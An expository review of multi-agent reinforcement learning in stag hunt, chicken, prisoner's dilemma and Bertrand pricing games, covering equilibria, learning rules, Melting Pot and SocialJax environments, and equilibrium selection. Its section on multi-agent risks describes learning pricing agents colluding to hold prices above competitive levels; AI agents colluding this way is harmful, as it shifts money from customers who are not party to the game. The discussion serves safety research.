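# Multi-agent reinforcement learning in stag hunt, chicken and Bertrand pricing games

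## The three games and the agents that learn to play them

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents act in the same environment and each learns by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers often start with small games from game theory because they can work out the possible outcomes on paper and compare them with what trained agents do. Three such games come up repeatedly in work on safety. In the stag hunt, two hunters can bring down a stag together or settle separately for a smaller meal. In chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. In Bertrand price competition, firms selling similar goods set prices, and customers buy from the cheapest.

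The players' interests partly agree and partly conflict in all three games. An agent can therefore learn to increase its own reward and still contribute to an outcome that is bad for somebody.

### Payoffs and equilibria

A stage game is a single round of simultaneous choices. If it has two interchangeable players with two actions each, four payoffs describe it completely. The actions are conventionally called "cooperate" and "defect". Each player gets R (reward) if both cooperate and P (punishment) if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets S (sucker) and the defector gets T (temptation).

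A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. If u is a player's payoff, s* its equilibrium strategy and o* the other players' equilibrium strategies, then u(s*, o*) ≥ u(s, o*) for every alternative s, and this holds for every player. A player with a pure strategy always takes the same action, while a player with a mixed strategy chooses among actions with fixed probabilities. John Nash proved in the early 1950s that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. His proof gives no quick way to find one, and Georgiou (2015), in *Elements of Game Theory*, cites later work by Daskalakis and Papadimitriou on how hard this is in general. In games with two players and two actions each, simple algebra is enough to find an equilibrium.

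*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) sets out the conditions that make such a game a social dilemma, in which individual and collective interests conflict. Mutual cooperation must be better than mutual defection (R > P), being exploited (R > S) and taking turns exploiting each other (2R > T + S). Players must also have a reason to defect, which can be greed, when a player gains by exploiting a cooperator (T > R), or fear, when a player loses by cooperating with a defector (P > S). The three tables below use the paper's numbers, with the row player's payoff first.

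The stag hunt has the ordering R > T ≥ P > S. There is fear in it but no greed.

| Stag hunt | Partner cooperates (hunts) | Partner defects (forages) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (hunt)** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect (forage)** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player who switches alone drops from 4 to 3 if both were hunting, and from 1 to 0 if both were foraging, so both outcomes are equilibria. Joint hunting is payoff-dominant because it gives each player more than any other equilibrium does. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player hunts with probability ½. If the partner hunts with probability p, hunting earns 4p on average and foraging earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. These are equal at p = ½, so neither player can gain by changing their own probability. Each player then averages 2, half of what they get from joint hunting.

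The break-even probability depends on the payoffs. *Environment Complexity and Nash Equilibria in a Sequential Social Dilemma* (Yasir, Howes and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the stag mauls a lone hunter. Each player gets 25 for a joint hunt, 2 for foraging and −1 for being mauled, so hunting has the higher expected payoff when the partner is more than 3/26 likely to join in, or about 12%. Risk dominance is based on how confident a player must be in the partner to hunt, and it matters a good deal for what learners do.

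Chicken has the ordering T > R > S > P. Players have a reason to defect out of greed but not out of fear, because mutual defection gives the worst payoff.

| Chicken | Partner cooperates (swerves) | Partner defects (drives on) |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate (swerve)** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Defect (drive on)** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Mutual swerving is not an equilibrium, since either driver could raise their payoff from 3 to 4 by going straight. The pure equilibria are the two outcomes in which exactly one driver yields, and the drivers rank them in opposite order. In the mixed equilibrium, each action again has probability ½, so a quarter of encounters end in a crash and the average payoff is 2, compared with 3 for two drivers who always swerve. Players in the stag hunt agree on which equilibrium is best but may fail to reach it, whereas drivers in chicken disagree on which is best. The payoffs also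 give two identical agents no basis for deciding which should yield.

The prisoner's dilemma, the best known of these games, has T > R > P > S, so players may defect out of both greed (T > R) and fear (P > S).

| Prisoner's dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Defect** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting gives a player a higher payoff whether the partner cooperates (4 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) explains that each player needs to know only its own payoffs to reason this way, and that mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the stag hunt and chicken, the best action depends on what the other player will do, so the learning process can determine the outcome.

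The stag hunt, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma can all be placed on one map of payoffs. *Bottom-Up Reputation Promotes Cooperation with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which calls chicken the snowdrift game, fixes R at 1 and P at 0 and varies T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. The game is a stag hunt when T is below 1 and S is below 0, chicken when T is above 1 and S is above 0, and a prisoner's dilemma when T is above 1 and S is below 0. In the remaining quarter there is no dilemma, because cooperating is better whatever the other player does. A small change in one payoff can therefore turn one game into another. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) keeps the same kind of conditions but gives each agent its own R, S, T and P, so the two players can have different stakes.

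### Price competition

A firm that sets a price has many more than two actions. The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described the pricing game in 1883 in a review of a book by Antoine Augustin Cournot, whose model had firms choosing quantities. In Bertrand's version, firms set prices and customers decide how much to buy and from whom.

In a simple Bertrand pricing game, two shops buy the same kettle for 10. A hundred customers each want one, will pay up to 20, and go to whichever shop is cheaper. If both shops charge 20, they split the customers and earn 500 each. If one drops its price to 19, it sells all hundred kettles and earns 900, while its rival earns nothing. The rival's best response is to charge 18, which earns it 800. The shops keep undercutting each other until the price is a step or two above 10 and a further cut gains nothing. As the price steps become smaller, the equilibrium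 price falls to cost and profit falls to zero. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because two firms are enough to eliminate profit, though one might expect them to have some power over their prices.

If the shops may charge only 20 or 19, they face a prisoner's dilemma: R is 500, T is 900, P is 450 and S is 0. For the shops, then, Bertrand competition is a dilemma in which "cooperation" means keeping the price up.

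Goods are rarely identical. If some customers stay with a brand that costs slightly more, a firm that raises its price loses only part of its trade. The equilibrium price is then above cost but below the price that a single owner of both firms would choose. The best-known experiments with learning agents use a market of this kind, in which a formula called logit demand divides the customers. The benchmark for those experiments is therefore the Nash price of the stage game rather than cost, and a supracompetitive price is one above that benchmark.

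### Repetition, memory and states

Two shops, or two self-driving cars on the same roads, meet more than once. Such encounters can be modelled as a repeated game, in which the players play the same stage game again and again. A policy (the rule by which a player chooses its actions) can then depend on what has happened so far, so players can reward each other or retaliate. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later payoffs count relative to earlier ones, and a player's total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nash noted in comments on an early experiment at the RAND Corporation that discounting is equivalent to a fixed chance that the game will end after each round. A γ of 0.99, the default in the experiments of Leibo and colleagues, corresponds to a 1% chance of ending after each round, or an average of 100 rounds.

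Nash also described a strategy that later writers named GRIM: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, two GRIM players each earn 3 per round, worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, worth 4 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is at least ⅓. The kettle shops can keep their prices high in the same way. If any price cut makes both shops charge cost forever after, a shop earns 500 in every round by keeping the high price, or 900 once by undercutting. Keeping the high price is at least as good when γ is at least 4/9.

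But always defecting is also an equilibrium of the repeated game, as is always charging the competitive price. Since theory allows both high and low prices, experiments are needed to find out which prices learning agents reach and whether any threat keeps them there.

Most environments of interest also change as the players act. A Markov game (many authors call it a stochastic game) captures this. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and the joint action, and a reward function for each player. If all players follow a joint policy π from state s, player i can expect

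V_i(s) = E[ r_i(s₀, a₀) + γ r_i(s₁, a₁) + γ² r_i(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s,

where a₀, a₁, … are the joint actions that π produces. A one-shot matrix game is the special case with a single state. A repeated game also fits, if the state records the last round's choices, and an agent with such a state can learn to answer a defection with a defection. An agent without it cannot, however long it trains, because every round looks the same to it. This small design choice will matter for the pricing experiments.

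The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) arranges these models in a hierarchy, with partially observable games at the top. In these games, each agent has incomplete information about the state and the others' actions, like traders who see a market price but not one another's orders. The book also stresses how much learning agents differ from the players in classical game theory, who are usually assumed to know the rules and everyone's payoffs. Learning agents typically start without knowing the other agents' reward functions or even their own, and observe only the rewards that follow their actions.

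### How the agents learn

Tabular Q-learning is the simplest method in common use. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for each state and action. The entry is a running estimate of the discounted reward that will follow if the agent takes action a in state s and then acts as well as it can. After each step, having received reward r and landed in state s′, the agent corrects the entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

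The maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the new estimate, based on the latest step, and the old one. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that difference the agent adds to the old estimate. To keep exploring, the agent takes a random action with some small probability ε and otherwise takes the action with the highest entry.

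For example, an agent might play a single-state stag hunt with α = 0.1 and γ = 0, so that only the immediate reward counts. Its entries are 2.0 for hunting and 1.9 for foraging, so it hunts. If the partner forages while exploring at random, the agent gets 0, and its entry for hunting falls to 2.0 + 0.1 × (0 − 2.0) = 1.8. This is below the entry for foraging, so a single failed hunt makes the agent switch to foraging. It will hunt again only if it explores or if low rewards from foraging pull that entry below 1.8.

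In environments with too many states for a table, a neural network can estimate the Q-values instead. Leibo and colleagues did this with deep Q-networks.

Policy gradient methods skip the table of values and adjust the policy directly. The policy has adjustable numbers θ, for example the weights of a network, and gives each action a probability π(a | s). In the basic version the agent plays for a while, adds up the discounted reward G that followed each action, and updates

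θ ← θ + α G ∇ log π(a | s)

where ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to θ. Actions that preceded high returns become more likely. Yasir and colleagues used a popular refinement, Proximal Policy Optimisation, which clips the objective so that no single update moves the policy far from the current one.

In a two-action game one can write down where this leads on average. Let the agent cooperate with probability p and its partner with probability q. The slope of the agent's expected payoff with respect to p is

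q(R − T) − (1 − q)(P − S)

The term R − T is negative when there is greed, and P − S is positive when there is fear. With the numbers in the tables, the slope is 2q − 1 in the stag hunt, 1 − 2q in chicken and −1 in the prisoner's dilemma. A learner that climbs this slope will hunt stag more often if its partner does so more than half the time. In chicken, it will swerve less often if its partner swerves more than half the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, it moves toward defection whatever its partner does.

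The slope depends on q, which changes during learning. This is the basic difficulty with independent learners, agents that each learn from their own rewards and treat the others as part of the environment. The standard guarantee that tabular Q-learning finds the best policy assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, but for an independent learner they change because the partner is learning too. If the partner in the stag hunt goes from hunting 60% of the time to 40%, the value of hunting falls from 2.4 to 1.6 and the value of foraging from 2.2 to 1.8, so foraging becomes the better action even though the game's payoffs have not changed. The partner is adjusting to the agent in the same way, so each agent's own learning helps change which action is best for it. Stored experience makes the problem worse because it describes how the partner used to behave, so Leibo and colleagues had their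 agents continually discard old data.

Researchers can reduce the problem by training both agents with one central controller, or by using opponent shaping, in which an agent takes account of how its behaviour changes what the other one learns. Independent learning is still the natural baseline, at least for questions of safety, because rival shops will not hand their pricing to a common controller. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) make the related point in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that a remedy which depends on every agent using the same learning algorithm is unlikely to help when self-interested actors build the agents separately. Leibo and colleagues wanted to describe what happens when each agent follows a given learning rule, so they treated the moving target as a property of the real world that their model ought to include.

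### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Risks that arise between AI systems have had less attention than risks from single ones. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 documents that classify AI risks and found multi-agent risks in only 7% of them. Hammond and colleagues give the fullest treatment, dividing the failures by the agents' goals and whether anyone wants them to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, conflict is the same failure among agents with different goals, and collusion is cooperation that nobody outside the group wants.

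The three games fit this division well, though not perfectly. A stag hunt that ends with both players foraging is a case of miscoordination. Hammond and colleagues reserve the term for agents with identical or nearly identical preferences, and stag hunters do not quite qualify because a lone forager gets 3 while the lone hunter gets 0. But they extend it to settings with a large element of common interest, and both hunters rank the same outcome first. For their example of pure miscoordination, they fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model already old by then, on opposite driving conventions for making way for emergency vehicles. One learned to pull right, as in the United States, and the other left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. Because training on opposite conventions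 largely builds in the failure, the result is little guide to how often such clashes would occur in practice. It does show that agents that are competent separately can fail together even when they have no conflict of interest.

Chicken falls under conflict, which Hammond and colleagues define as any outcome in a mixed-motive game where one player could be made better off without making another worse off. By that test only the crash counts. When one driver yields and gets 1 while the other gets 4, the result may be unfair, but neither could do better without the other doing worse. A study of chicken therefore needs to measure both how often the agents crash and how often each one yields, since the same agent may keep yielding even when crashes are rare. The boundary between conflict and miscoordination is also a matter of degree. Hammond and colleagues class two autonomous cars on the same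 road as a miscoordination problem, because each would lose far more in a collision than it could gain from a risky overtaking manoeuvre. In payoff terms, T is barely above R and P is disastrous. With a high enough T, the same situation would be a conflict.

They expect miscoordination to fade as AI systems get better at communicating and at modelling one another. Greater capability may worsen conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' incentives work against the desired outcome.

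Bertrand pricing is the standard example of collusion, where cooperation between the agents is harmful. In the stag hunt, designers want the agents to reach mutual cooperation, and every method that helps them do so improves safety. When two pricing agents cooperate, they raise prices for customers, who are not players in the game and whose losses appear in neither agent's reward. At a price of 20, the kettle shops make 1,000 between them and their customers gain nothing, since a kettle is worth only 20 to them. At 11, the shops make 100 and the customers gain 900. In this example the high price only moves money from customers to shops, but where some customers would stop buying, it also reduces the total gain. A researcher who scored the agents by their combined reward, which is a sensible measure in the stag hunt, would give the colluding shops the highest score.

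## Turning a payoff table into a learning environment

A payoff table has four cells and no time, space or movement. To train agents on one, a researcher must decide what each agent observes, what it can do at each step and when its payoff arrives. Those choices can change which outcome the agents settle on, even if the four payoffs stay the same. The simplest option is to have the agents play the same table repeatedly. A researcher can also put the table inside a small world where agents have to gather the means to cooperate or defect, or build a game without a table whose incentives only resemble those of one.

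### Repeating the table

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) treats the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a Markov game with five states. One is the start, and the other four are the possible outcomes of the last round: CC, CD, DC and DD. The first letter is the agent's own action and the second is its partner's, so one agent's CD is the other's DC.

A policy is then five numbers, the probabilities of cooperating in each state. With the states ordered start, CC, CD, DC, DD, an agent that always defects has the policy (0, 0, 0, 0, 0). Tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the partner's last action, is (1, 1, 0, 1, 0). GRIM is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The last two differ only when a partner who has defected goes back to cooperating, after which tit-for-tat cooperates again and GRIM keeps defecting.

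With so few numbers, a researcher can calculate returns without simulating any play. Suppose that after some outcome the agent cooperates with probability p and its partner with probability q. The next outcome is CC with probability pq, CD with probability p(1 − q), DC with probability (1 − p)q and DD with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). If the matrix M holds these probabilities for all four outcomes, the vector v₀ holds those of the first round, and r = (R, S, T, P), the agent's expected discounted return is

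V = v₀ᵀ (I − γM)⁻¹ r

where I is the identity matrix. Foerster and colleagues had independent learners climb the exact gradient of this quantity, with γ = 0.96 and payoffs of −1 each for mutual cooperation and −2 each for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs the learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost what they would have got by defecting throughout. Remembering the last round makes it possible to reciprocate, but independent learners did not usually learn to do so. Agents that used opponent shaping averaged −1.06 with the same five states, so the environment itself was not the obstacle.

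The number of states grows quickly with more actions or a longer memory. Remembering two rounds of a two-action game takes 21 states, and remembering one round in which two firms each choose from ten prices takes 101. The pricing environments discussed later are of this kind.

### Collecting a strategy on a grid

An agent playing a repeated game from a payoff table can cooperate by choosing a single action, whereas cooperating in Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of more than 50 multi-agent environments, takes more than one. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a family of these environments called "in the matrix", which includes stag hunt, chicken and the prisoner's dilemma.

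Each agent starts with one unit of every resource and walks around a grid picking up more. In the stag hunt, green resources stand for stag and red ones for hare. When one agent hits another with its "interaction beam", the proportions in each agent's inventory become a mixed strategy, and each agent receives its expected payoff from those two strategies. If v is the firing agent's vector of proportions, w is the other agent's, and A is the payoff matrix, the firing agent gets vᵀAw. Both agents then leave the grid for a few steps and return with fresh inventories.

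In this stag hunt, each agent gets 4 if both hunt stag, 0 if it hunts stag alone, and 2 if it chooses hare, whatever its partner does. An agent that has picked up five stag resources holds six stag and one hare, so it hunts stag with probability 6/7. Two such agents get 4 × (6/7)² + 2 × 1/7, or about 3.2 each, compared with 2 each if neither had collected anything. Collecting more stag resources brings the payoff closer to 4 but leaves less time for further encounters.

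Cooperation in these environments is therefore a matter of degree, and an agent can partly anticipate its partner's. Each agent sees an area of 11 by 11 squares, most of it in front. It cannot see its partner's inventory, but it can watch what the partner picks up or notice which resources are gone. In the two-player "repeated" versions, trained agents usually meet more than 50 times in an episode. In the eight-player "arena" versions, they can also choose whom to approach. The experiments with risk-averse agents discussed later use the stag hunt.

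In Melting Pot's chicken, two agents earn more by taking turns as the hawk than by always playing dove. Two doves (the agents that swerve) get 3 each (R), a dove that meets a hawk gets 2 (S), the hawk gets 5 (T), and two hawks get nothing. Agents that take turns therefore average 3.5, which breaks the condition 2R > T + S that Leibo and colleagues set for a social dilemma. A researcher who measured cooperation by counting dove choices would score the turn-taking pair lower than the two constant doves, even though it earns more.

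### Testing with unfamiliar partners

Agents that train together can adapt so closely to one another that their scores don't reliably show how they would do with other agents. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a maker of self-driving cars that does not know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The paper separates the physical environment, called the substrate, from a background population of agents trained in advance. Developers may train on the substrate as much as they like, but never with the background population. A test scenario combines the two, and the score is the average return of only the agents under test.

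Agapiou and colleagues provide ten such scenarios for the two-player stag hunt and ten for two-player chicken. The table lists some of the partners and the behaviour that does well against each.

| Background partner | Stag hunt | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | Hunt stag | Play hawk |
| Always defects | Hunt hare | Play dove |
| Cooperates until the first defection, then always defects | Hunt stag | Mostly play dove |
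| Tit-for-tat | Hunt stag | Alternate hawk and dove with the partner |
| Defects until punished, then plays tit-for-tat | Punish, then hunt stag | Punish, then alternate |

An agent cannot do well in all of these with one fixed action, and it cannot retrain during the test, so it has to work out from a few encounters what kind of partner it has. A high score can also come at the partner's expense. Against a partner that always plays dove, for example, an agent scores highest by exploiting it. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the background agents' returns, as an indication of how the tested agents might affect people.

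They trained several standard algorithms for a billion steps per agent. Agents rewarded for the group's average return did worse across the whole suite than agents rewarded for their own, but they did best in the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. Scores usually run from 0 for an agent acting at random to 1 for an agent trained directly on the test, which can be misleading. In Coins, an environment where an agent can harm its partner by taking coins of the partner's colour, the random agent did so badly that every algorithm seemed to do well, even though none had learned to cooperate.

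### Gathering and Wolfpack

The 2017 paper by Leibo and colleagues uses two games that have no payoff table. In Gathering, two players collect apples on a grid. Each apple gives a reward of 1 and grows back after a fixed delay. The players also have a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a set time. A hit earns no reward, so the only reason to fire is to collect apples without competition. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey animal. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain radius gets a reward, which is larger if both are there.

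Leibo and colleagues argue that cooperation is a property of policies, not of individual actions, because no single action in either game amounts to cooperating. A step to the left, for example, may take a player towards an apple or into position for a shot. Cooperation also comes in degrees, and because a policy plays out over time, each player can respond to what the other has started to do.

To sort policies into cooperative and defecting ones, a researcher needs a measure of behaviour. For Gathering, Leibo and colleagues measured how often a player used the beam, relative to the time both players were in the game. For Wolfpack, they used the average number of wolves present at a capture. They formally define a policy as cooperative if its measure falls on one side of a threshold, defecting if it falls beyond a second threshold, and neither if it falls in between.

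After 40 million training steps, players in Gathering fired more when apples were scarce and when a hit kept the rival out for longer. In Wolfpack, a larger group reward and a larger capture radius led to more joint captures. Some wolves learned to meet first and then hunt together, while others learned to find the prey and wait for their partner.

### Reading the payoffs from play

If cooperation is a property of policies, then R, S, T and P must be defined by policies too. The researcher trains one set of policies under conditions that produce cooperation and another under conditions that produce defection, then plays every pairing of the two kinds in the game of interest and averages the returns over many episodes. The average return is R for each of two cooperators, P for each of two defectors, and, in a mixed pair, S for the cooperator and T for the defector. The researcher then checks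 these averages against the conditions for a social dilemma, as with any other payoff table.

Suppose the test gave the following numbers of apples per episode in Gathering. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Illustrative returns | Peaceful partner | Aggressive partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Peaceful** | 60, 60 | 20, 75 |
| **Aggressive** | 75, 20 | 30, 30 |

Here T − R is 15, so there is greed, and P − S is 10, so there is fear. The other conditions also hold (60 is more than 30 and 20, and 120 is more than 95), so this is a prisoner's dilemma. If the apples grew back faster and an aggressive player got only 55 against a peaceful one, there would be no greed and the game would be a stag hunt.

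In the experiments, most versions of Gathering that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive players tend to take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never gets that time. Wolfpack produced all three games (prisoner's dilemma, chicken and stag hunt), depending on its settings.

Two environments with the same kind of payoff table can still respond differently to a change in the learner. When Leibo and colleagues gave agents larger neural networks, defection increased in Gathering and decreased in Wolfpack. They attribute this to how hard each behaviour is to learn, which the payoffs R, S, T and P do not measure. In Gathering, a player can collect apples while almost ignoring its rival, but it has to learn to aim in order to defect. In Wolfpack, hunting alone is easier than coordinating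 with a partner.

The result also depends on which policies the researcher picks as cooperative. Leibo and colleagues took their peaceful policies from agents trained with plentiful apples or short removals, and their aggressive ones from agents trained with scarce apples and long removals. The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much this choice can matter. Suppose the payoffs are R = 3, S = 0, T = 4 and P = 1, with γ = 0.96, and returns are expressed as discounted averages per round. If "always cooperate" stands for cooperation and "always defect" for defection, the resulting payoffs are those of the original prisoner's dilemma. If tit-for-tat stands for cooperation instead, two cooperators still get 3 each and two defectors still get 1 each. Against a constant defector, tit-for-tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in every later round, an average of 0.96, while the defector gets 4 and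 then 1, an average of 1.12. The order is now R > T > P > S, which is a stag hunt.

The game is the same in both cases, so the label applies to a game together with two chosen sets of policies. Leibo and colleagues include those sets in their formal definition, but anyone who says only that an environment "is a prisoner's dilemma" leaves them out.

### Current tools

*SocialJax* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of the same test to nine environments, most of them adapted from Melting Pot. Agents trained on a shared reward serve as cooperators, and agents trained on their own rewards serve as defectors. Four payoffs are not enough to describe a game with more than two players, so the paper plots the average return of a cooperator and of a defector against the number of other players who cooperate. This plot is called a Schelling diagram, after the economist Thomas Schelling.

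Coop Mining, one of the nine, has rules that resemble a stag hunt. An agent can mine iron alone for a reward of 1, while gold gives a larger reward but needs several miners. The diagram shows that the main reason to defect is greed, because agents that go for gold leave the iron to anyone who does not. A designer going by the rules alone might have expected the main reason to be fear.

SocialJax's main practical advantage is speed. It runs on JAX, a Python library that executes numerical code in parallel on graphics processors. On the same machine, a billion training steps of Coins took under 3 hours in SocialJax and about 150 hours in Melting Pot with RLlib, a standard training library. The speedup comes from running thousands of copies of the game at once, since a single copy is slower than the original. SocialJax has an eight-player prisoner's dilemma of the "in the matrix" type but no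 stag hunt or chicken.

Its baseline results also suggest that partial reward sharing can produce more cooperation than full sharing. Guo and colleagues tested a scheme in which agents exchange part of their rewards. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody keeps a river clean, agents earned nothing when trained on their own rewards, 970 when they shared rewards fully, and 1,780 when a reward to another player was worth half as much to them as one of their own. Guo and colleagues suggest that full sharing makes it harder for an agent to tell which of its actions helped. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents earned 144 with no sharing, 227 with full sharing and 260 with the same partial sharing.

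### When failing to hunt looks like defecting

In all the environments above, agents must learn how to move while learning whether to cooperate. Yasir and colleagues tested how this affects a stag hunt. Two agents, a stag and two plants share a 5-by-5 grid, and each agent sees the whole grid. The rewards are as given earlier (25 each for a joint hunt, 2 for foraging and −1 for a lone hunter), and a joint hunt requires both agents to be on the stag's square at the same time. The design keeps the game close to one-shot by freezing each agent after its first reward, and the episode ends when both have received one.

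The stag hunt environment had eight variants, made by switching three features between fixed and random: where the agents start, where the stag starts and how it moves. The stag either walks towards the nearest agent, which is the easier setting, or wanders at random. Independent learners trained five times in each variant. In five variants, their combined reward stayed well above 4, the total for two foragers, but below 50, the total for two successful hunters. In the other three, all with a wandering stag, it rarely rose above 4. Tuning the learning settings and training for 12 times as long did not help.

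Yasir and colleagues then trained agents for those three variants in two stages. In the first stage, plants were worth nothing and every step carried a penalty of 0.5, so hunting was the only way to earn a reward. In the second stage, the normal rewards returned. These agents kept hunting and earned much more than foragers. The payoff test then used them as cooperators and the original agents as defectors. The table below shows the row player's results over 5,000 episodes. The last column gives the break-even probability of a cooperative partner, calculated from the other four.

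| Start positions (stag wanders in all three) | R | S | T | P | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents fixed, stag fixed | 15.29 | 0.49 | 2.02 | 1.98 | 10% |
| Agents random, stag fixed | 10.76 | 0.45 | 1.95 | 1.93 | 14% |
| Agents random, stag random | 8.38 | 0.42 | 1.96 | 1.95 | 19% |

All three are stag hunts. R is far below 25, so even the trained hunters often fail to catch the stag together, and they succeed less often as more of the start positions become random.

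Yasir and colleagues conclude that complexity pushes agents towards the risk-dominant equilibrium. They take this to be joint foraging, because a forager cannot be mauled. Under the usual definition, however, the risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to pick either action. Against such a partner in the first variant, hunting would earn about 7.9 and foraging 2.0. Hunting is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant in all three variants, so the payoffs do not explain why the agents forage.

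In a control experiment in the same paper, Yasir and colleagues trained a single controller that moved both agents and maximised their combined reward. It did poorly in the same three variants, even though it had no partner to distrust and no reason to defect. This suggests a different explanation, that much of the problem is discovering how to catch a moving stag. Both agents have to reach the stag's square together before they ever see the large reward, and an agent that arrives early loses a point, while the plants stay where they are. The success of the two-stage training also fits this explanation, because the agents continued to hunt once they had learned how.

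The number of random features does not predict the results well either. Agents failed when only the stag's movement was random but did better when its starting position was random too. "Complexity" in this study is better understood as several obstacles to learning than as a single quantity that reduces cooperation.

It matters for safety whether agents forage because they distrust their partner or because they cannot hunt. If they cannot hunt, more capable agents may learn to without any change in incentives, as the larger networks did in Wolfpack. Greater capability is less reassuring in Gathering, where agents with small networks were more peaceful partly because aiming is hard to learn. A peaceful result there may not hold for more capable agents.

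## Which equilibrium learners reach in the stag hunt

Much of the trouble Yasir and colleagues' agents had seems to have come from learning to catch the stag. In a plain payoff table, hunting the stag is a single action, but learners can still settle on the worse equilibrium if the penalty for hunting alone is large enough.

### Payoff dominance and risk dominance

Joint hunting and joint foraging are often called the stag and hare equilibria, and stag is the payoff-dominant one. Whether a player should hunt also depends on what it expects of its partner. The break-even probability found earlier for particular payoffs has a general form. If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting is better when q(R − T) is greater than (1 − q)(P − S), which means when q is above

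q* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S))

A player loses R − T by abandoning a joint hunt and P − S by hunting while the other forages. With R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, both losses are 1 and q* is ½. If the stag injures a lone hunter, so that S = −10, the second loss rises to 11 and q* rises to 11/12, or about 92%.

The risk-dominant action is the better reply to a partner who is equally likely to play stag or hare, so hare is risk-dominant when q* is above ½ and stag is when q* is below ½. Neither is risk-dominant at S = 0. If the two players have different payoffs, the test uses both players' losses. For each equilibrium, Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, multiply the amounts each player would lose by being the only one to leave it. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant.

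Changing S doesn't change the payoffs at either equilibrium, because nobody hunts alone in either of them. At S = −10, two hunters still get 4 each and two foragers still get 1 each.

John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten defined payoff dominance and risk dominance in a 1988 book. They thought that rational players should choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium when it differs from the risk-dominant one, but Harsanyi switched to risk dominance in 1995. Both positions are about players who can reason about the whole payoff table. Learning agents adjust step by step, so their starting point and learning rule also affect which equilibrium they reach.

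### Two gradient learners

Suppose two independent learners hunt with probabilities p and q, and each follows the slope of its own expected payoff. The first agent's slope, given earlier as q(R − T) − (1 − q)(P − S), equals k(q − q*), where k = (R − T) + (P − S). The second agent's slope is k(p − q*). Each agent becomes more likely to hunt if its partner's probability is above q*, and less likely if it is below. The table shows how several pairs of learners behave in the two games, with the first agent's number first.

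| Starting probabilities | Slopes at S = 0 | Outcome | Slopes at S = −10 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.30 | −0.4, −0.4 | Hare | −7.4, −7.4 | Hare |
| 0.60, 0.60 | +0.2, +0.2 | Stag | −3.8, −3.8 | Hare |
| 0.80, 0.30 | −0.4, +0.6 | Stag | −7.4, −1.4 | Hare |
| 0.90, 0.90 | +0.8, +0.8 | Stag | −0.2, −0.2 | Hare |
| 0.95, 0.85 | +0.7, +0.9 | Stag | −0.8, +0.4 | Hare |
| 0.99, 0.88 | +0.76, +0.98 | Stag | −0.44, +0.88 | Stag |
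| 0.95, 0.95 | +0.9, +0.9 | Stag | +0.4, +0.4 | Stag |

When the slopes have opposite signs, the outcome depends on the sum of the two hunting probabilities, p + q. Adding the slopes gives k(p + q − 2q*), so p + q moves away from 2q*. Subtracting them gives −k(p − q), so the gap between p and q shrinks. A pair that starts with p + q above 2q* ends up hunting, and a pair that starts below it ends up foraging. At S = 0 the threshold is 1, so the pair at 0.80 and 0.30, with a sum of 1.10, recovers. At S = −10 it is 1.83, so two agents that each hunt 90% of the time, with a sum of 1.80, end up foraging.

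If a researcher picks both starting probabilities at random between 0 and 1, the share of starting points that lead to stag is 2(1 − q*)² whenever q* is at least ½. The stag equilibrium's basin of attraction therefore shrinks from half of the starting points at S = 0 to 1 in 72, or 1.4%, at S = −10, even though its payoff stays the same.

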